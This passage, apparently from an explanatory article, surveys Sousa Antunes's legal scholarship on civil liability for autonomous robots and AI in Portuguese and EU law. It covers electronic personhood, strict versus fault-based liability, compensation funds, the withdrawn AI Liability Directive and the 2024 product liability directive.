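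This applies the concern of his doctoral thesis to a new setting, but he does not explain how the grading would work. The private penalty he proposed for the Civil Code in the same year would not provide a method, because it applied only to intentional wrongs and the café owner was at most careless.

### Robots that act on their own

All of this assumes that robots depend on human programming and control. Antunes thinks their legal status becomes a proper subject for debate once they have a general ability to act without human instructions or control. The Parliament had already asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", with a duty to make good any damage they cause.

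He first objects to treating this as a choice between human and robot liability, because an autonomous robot can still work for somebody's benefit and somebody may still have a duty to supervise it. He then brings back the rules about relations between people that he had set aside for simpler machines, including Article 491 and the liability of employers and others who have someone act for them. The robot would now resemble the child in his master's thesis more than the chair, and the café would still be liable for it.

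Some robots might have no such link to any human being, and he writes that the law then has a duty to the injured person to hold the electronic entity liable. So he doesn't oppose electronic personality, though he doesn't quite endorse it. Some lawyers tie legal personality to being human, while others see it only as a technique for assigning rights and duties. He asks whether the second view deserves support but doesn't answer.

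His main doubt is about the words "any damage". The Parliament accepted that AI might one day surpass human intellectual capacity, and he asks why robots should be subject to a stricter form of liability if they become more capable than people. He leans towards fault-based liability for such robots. He argues that even a machine with no moral sense can be at fault, because fault in civil liability is largely a rational judgement about choices. Civil liability mainly aims to compensate, whereas criminal law depends much more on moral blame.

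The standard would have to change, however. Portuguese courts compare a defendant with the *bom pai de família*, the "good father of a family", their version of the reasonably careful person. Antunes would compare the robot with the best it could have done in the circumstances. A waiter who stacks chairs at dusk might not be at fault for failing to notice somebody behind him, but a robot with sensors on every side would be if it could have detected that person and stopped.

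A standard this high could come close to strict liability in practice, since investigators can often find something that an excellent machine might have done better. It could also affect the café's liability. Under Article 500 of the Civil Code, a person who has someone else act for them is liable without personal fault, but normally only if the one who acted is liable too. If that rule covered robots, the passer-by could prove that the robot fell short of the standard and then collect from the café. Sousa Antunes does not make this connection, but it would make proving the robot's fault useful even if the robot owned nothing.

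A robot without an employer would still need a source of money. The Parliament suggested linking each registered robot to a compensation fund, so the people and companies paying into the fund would ultimately bear the cost. He notes that the fund's liability could be capped, in which case an electronic person might owe more than anyone would pay on its behalf.

He also considers harm done to robots. If someone wrecks a robot that has kept an elderly man company for years, the law could treat it as a broken appliance and award the man its price. Antunes wonders whether that would be enough when the user has also suffered non-financial harm, but he does not pursue the question.

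## His criticism of the EU's AI liability plans

In 2019 Sousa Antunes wanted strict liability for robots, backed by wide insurance. The European Parliament proposed something similar for the most dangerous AI systems in 2020, but he objected that it did too little for the people those systems injure. Parliament's resolution, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, asked the Commission for a regulation on operators, the people or businesses that run or control an AI system. It passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. Operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable and would have to take out insurance. For all other systems, the law would presume the operator's fault.

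Sousa Antunes finished his reply on 22 November 2020, a month after the vote. An English version, *Civil Liability Applicable to Artificial Intelligence* (Antunes, 2020), appeared online that year. A Portuguese version, *A responsabilidade civil aplicável à inteligência artificial* (Antunes, 2021), appeared in the journal that had published his article on robots. In October 2023, a chapter with the same English title (Antunes, 2023) came out in a book edited by Phillip Morgan on accidents with autonomous systems.

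### A scan at the bottom of the list

A man comes to a private hospital with a sudden headache. A program sorts brain scans by urgency and puts his near the bottom of the list. A radiologist opens the scan six hours later and finds a bleed. The man never regains the use of his left arm, which costs him €200,000 in care and lost earnings. The hospital runs the program, a software company wrote and updates it, and another company maintains the scanner.

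Under the resolution's version of presumed fault, the hospital would pay nothing if it could show that it chose a suitable system, set it up correctly, monitored it and installed the available updates. A well-run hospital could prove all this from its records, but under strict liability it would have to pay anyway.

The patient's claim might well have fallen under the rules on presumed fault. Parliament treated a system as high-risk only if it acted autonomously and had a significant potential to cause harm at random, and it thought such technology was still very rare. Antunes objects to grading the risk at all. Nearly all AI systems connect to other systems, depend on outside data and are open to cyberattack, which weakens the operator's control. Other strict liability rules do not grade danger this way. The Civil Code applies the same rule to a new lorry in a city and an old car on a farm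 track, and the 1985 directive on defective products covers both kettles and chainsaws.

Parliament appealed to proportionality because it was worried about start-ups and small firms. But strict liability costs little where harm is rare. A bookshop whose program recommends a book the customer dislikes owes nothing under either rule. The worry is more serious for a small firm whose system occasionally causes expensive harm, though the victims of that harm also have the most to lose.

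Antunes also finds the rules on presumed fault inconsistent. If a hacker altered the sorting program and nobody could trace him, even a careful hospital would have to pay. Parliament had thus chosen a fault rule but made operators liable without fault for an event they could hardly control.

His most concrete objections concern the amount of compensation. For high-risk systems, the resolution capped it at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property. Everyone injured by the same operation of a system would share the €2 million. If one night's faulty sorting counted as a single operation and caused forty patients losses of €200,000 each, each would receive €50,000. Yet Parliament classed systems as high-risk partly because of the number of people they might harm. Antunes accepts that compulsory insurance needs caps, but suggests raising them with the number of likely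 victims. The Civil Code already sets different caps for individual and collective transport.

The resolution also covered serious harm to personal interests such as dignity, but only if it led to a verifiable economic loss. For example, if a program wrongly listed a man as a drug addict but he kept his job, he would receive nothing for the humiliation. Antunes calls this condition incomprehensible because European legal systems traditionally compensate such suffering even without economic loss.

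He wanted a different system for high-risk cases, in which social security or a separate compensation fund would pay the injured person without proof that anyone was liable. Operators would finance the system, and courts would then apply the ordinary liability rules among those who had caused the harm. He also supported electronic persons, provided that somebody financed them, a question he had left open in 2019. Parliament had included electronic persons in its 2017 plans but had since dropped the idea, and it kept funds only for exceptional cases, such as mass harm far above the caps.

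He acknowledges that Mafalda Miranda Barbosa disagrees with him on both points. She rejects electronic persons and would use funds only as a backstop. Portugal's motor guarantee fund is a backstop of this kind, paying when the driver at fault is uninsured or unidentified. Matos (2021) discusses a guarantee fund together with compulsory insurance and a compulsory register of robots.

The fund also brings back the distinction Antunes had just criticised, because only victims of high-risk systems would have access to it and everyone else would still have to sue.

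### Easier proof, the same fault

On 28 September 2022 the Commission published two proposals. One would replace the 1985 directive and keep producers strictly liable. The other, the AI Liability Directive proposal, covered claims against people and businesses whose fault had led an AI system to cause harm. The Commission declined to make operators of high-risk systems strictly liable and postponed the question until a review five years after the deadline for member states to adopt national laws.

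The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made fault easier to prove. A court could order the hospital to disclose evidence about a high-risk system and, if the hospital refused, could presume that it had breached its duty of care. Once the patient had established fault, the court could presume that the fault caused what the program did. If the hospital had ignored warnings about the program, for example, the court could presume that this caused the program to misplace his scan. But he would still have to prove that the six-hour delay caused him to lose the use of his arm.

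Sousa Antunes responded in a working paper, *Non-contractual liability applicable to artificial intelligence* (Antunes, 2023), which he also presented as a talk that May. He first argues that the proposal breached subsidiarity. Under this rule, in areas where the EU shares power with its member states, the EU may act only if the states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves and the EU can do better. The Commission's aim was to stop national liability laws from diverging.

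Antunes replies that the proposal would have left the main difference in place. For dangerous activities, some countries presume fault and others impose strict liability. If both treated the sorting of scans as dangerous, a hospital whose records proved it had taken care would avoid liability where fault is presumed but pay damages where liability is strict. Making fault easier to prove would change neither result, because the first hospital already has to prove its own care and the second is liable regardless. The proposal also set only minimum standards, so countries could have kept or adopted rules more favourable to claimants.

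He concludes that the proposal would mainly have helped people harmed by medium- and low-risk systems. Even they could have relied on the presumption of causation only if a court found it excessively difficult for them to prove the causal link.

This assumes that national courts would apply their rules on dangerous activities, or similar rules on things, animals or vehicles, to high-risk AI. That is plausible for a surgical robot. But the AI Act also classes as high-risk many programs that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, and a court is unlikely to call recruitment a dangerous activity. A rejected applicant may well have to prove fault, and the proposal would have helped with that. Even sorting scans is a doubtful case, since Antunes writes only of "certain medical activities".

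Subsidiarity is also difficult to use as an argument for a stronger law, because the rule exists to restrain the EU. If a proposal adds nothing, the obvious response is to drop it and leave the matter to the member states. Antunes avoids this conclusion because he agrees with the Commission that companies trading across borders need common rules. He objects that this proposal would not have provided them. That is a good argument against the proposal, but it does not show that the EU should set up a fund.

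Antunes also infers that large companies decisively influenced the delay, although his only evidence is that the outcome matched their wishes. Of the 233 respondents who answered the question on strict liability for AI in the Commission's 2021–22 consultation, most favoured an EU rule, including almost all the small and medium-sized companies. Most business associations and large companies did not. He accuses the large companies of contradicting themselves, because they had complained about fragmented national laws. But a company can consistently want a single fault-based rule for the whole EU. The proposal would not have provided one, because countries could keep their stricter rules.

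Other scholars also preferred strict liability. Antunes cites Ernst Karner and Gerald Spindler, who favour it for high-risk systems. The Commission's own expert group had supported it in 2019 for technologies that operate in public places and typically cause significant harm. Torres (2024), in *Analysis of the Resolution of the European Parliament from October 20th 2020*, compares the resolution with the later proposal and prefers the resolution's approach.

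### The risk that the AI Act accepts

The working paper's case for a fund is based on two principles of EU policy. The precautionary principle lets lawmakers act against a serious danger before science has established it. It entered EU environmental policy with the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 and later spread to other fields, such as health. Under the innovation principle, lawmakers should consider how much a precautionary rule would hinder innovation. Twelve chief executives of multinational companies proposed this principle in a letter to the heads of the EU institutions in October 2013, and twenty-two signed another letter in 2014. In 2018 the Commission promised to apply the innovation principle to new rules on AI.

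Antunes thinks innovation prevailed in the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. He worked from the 2021 draft, which required providers to manage known and foreseeable risks but allowed residual risks that were "judged acceptable". The final Act kept this approach. An acceptable risk might be that the sorting program misplaces one urgent scan in 5,000, if reading scans in order of arrival would delay more urgent cases. The decision to use the program may then be right. In its *Relatório do resumo da avaliação de impacto* (2022), the European Commission also expected AI products to be safer than traditional ones, though accidents would continue.

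But the man with the paralysed arm is the one in 5,000 who was injured, and a claim based on fault fails if everybody took the care the law required. Antunes argues that society can accept a risk without requiring the injured person to accept the damage. In his view, lawmakers may favour innovation when they decide which systems to allow, but they must then exercise precaution through the rules on compensation.

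He supports this with the history of product liability. In the 1985 directive, European lawmakers called strict liability the only adequate way to share the risks of modern production fairly. In 1999 they said the directive struck a reasonable balance among consumer protection, innovation and other interests. Antunes argues that the Commission therefore needed more than a general concern about harming innovation to justify sparing operators from strict liability. He adds that a dangerous system exposes the patient to the same risk whether the patient sues its producer or its operator.

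Product liability law also gives producers a defence if scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect when the product went on sale. Antunes reads this defence narrowly, so that even a minority opinion defeats it if scientifically well founded. If one research group had shown that such programs miss small bleeds, the software company could not use the defence just because most experts had overlooked the problem.

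### Pay first, sue afterwards

Antunes thinks strict liability for operators is justified for high-risk systems, but he no longer thinks it is enough. The patient would still have to trace his injury through the program, its latest update, the scanner and the hospital's network, and the case could take years. With a compensation fund, he would apply and receive his €200,000 without having to prove who was liable. The fund could then try to recover the money from the hospital or the software company.

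Antunes proposes that public money cover at least part of the cost of compensating victims of high-risk AI. He compares them to people whose interests the state sacrifices for everyone's benefit. Portuguese law compensates such people if their damage is special and abnormal. In a 2012 case about birds slaughtered to protect public health, the court considered the owner's loss special because all consumers benefited and only the owners of the birds suffered. Antunes argues that Europe likewise benefits from rules that help its AI companies compete, so European funds should help to compensate those who are injured. Operators would also contribute.

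The state ordered the slaughter of the birds but only allows the hospital to use the program, which weakens the comparison. The state also allows driving, and vehicle owners pay for the insurance that covers most of the harm it causes. The treaty article that contains the precautionary principle also includes the principle that the polluter should pay, which would put the cost on the hospital and the software company. Public funding is easier to defend for rare, very large losses that the companies could not cover.

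A fund would not remove the problem of causation either, since the bleed might have paralysed the man's arm anyway. If the fund paid everyone who got worse after a program had handled their scan, it would become general health insurance. If it investigated each case, it would bring back some of the delay and expense. New Zealand's accident scheme pays without fault but still has to decide whether treatment caused an injury. Antunes refers to damage "associated with" high-risk systems, a phrase that leaves open how close the link must be.

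A fund could also weaken deterrence, as insurance can. Antunes replies that liability would still apply to harm from other AI systems, and that the fund could recover its money from those responsible. This answer is reasonable, though incomplete, because a fund that handled hundreds of claims about the same program could spot a pattern that no single patient would see, and could afford experts.

But the fund would have to prove much of what was too hard for the patient to prove. If it had to show a lack of care, it would recover nothing from a hospital with perfect records. Deterrence would then depend largely on how much each hospital contributed to the fund. Hospitals would have a reason to choose safer software if those with more accidents paid more, but not if everyone paid the same. The working paper does not specify how to set contributions. Public money in the fund would weaken the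 incentive further.

By 2023 he no longer argued for electronic persons, and he supported a fund partly paid for with public money instead of industry-funded insurance. In the article on the resolution he had argued that the features common to AI justified strict liability in general, but the working paper suggests that common rules for systems that are not high-risk could rest on a breach of due care, which is much closer to the Commission's approach.

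### Withdrawal and the new product rules

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it foresaw no agreement, and it formally did so in October. The withdrawal also ended the promised review of strict liability. A patient's claim against a hospital that uses AI therefore still depends on national law. Sousa Antunes's 2025 book is *A responsabilidade civil extracontratual aplicável à inteligência artificial: entre o presente e o futuro* (non-contractual liability for AI, between the present and the future).

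The other proposal became law in October 2024 as *Diretiva (UE) 2024/2853 do Parlamento Europeu e do Conselho* (2024). It treats software as a product and drops the minimum value for property damage. According to Morais Leitão's *New rules on product liability* (2024), it also adds psychological harm and corrupted data to the damage producers must compensate. Antunes had studied the old limits in *Responsabilidade civil do produtor* (2019), an article on the losses producers must compensate in the digital age.

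The patient would gain most from the new rules on proof. If technical complexity made his case excessively difficult to prove, the court would presume a defect and its link to his injury once he showed that both were likely. The presumption would cover the link between the program and the injury to his arm, which the withdrawn proposal left him to prove. He could use it against the software company, but not against a hospital that only used the program.

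Member states must adopt the rules by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from less than four months before the deadline, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had fully adopted them. It listed Portugal among five countries with "no known public progress". Until Portugal acts, its 1989 decree-law on defective products remains in force. After the deadline, Portuguese courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a directive does not by itself create obligations between private parties. The new rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, so a program that the hospital bought earlier would normally remain under the old rules.

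National laws will also continue to differ. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that business leaders and lawyers at a Brussels meeting in March 2026 warned that uneven national laws could fragment the market. The directive lets countries depart from the defence for defects that no scientist could have detected, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude this defence while Germany keeps it for most products. A patient injured by such a defect could therefore win against the software company in Finland but lose in Germany.
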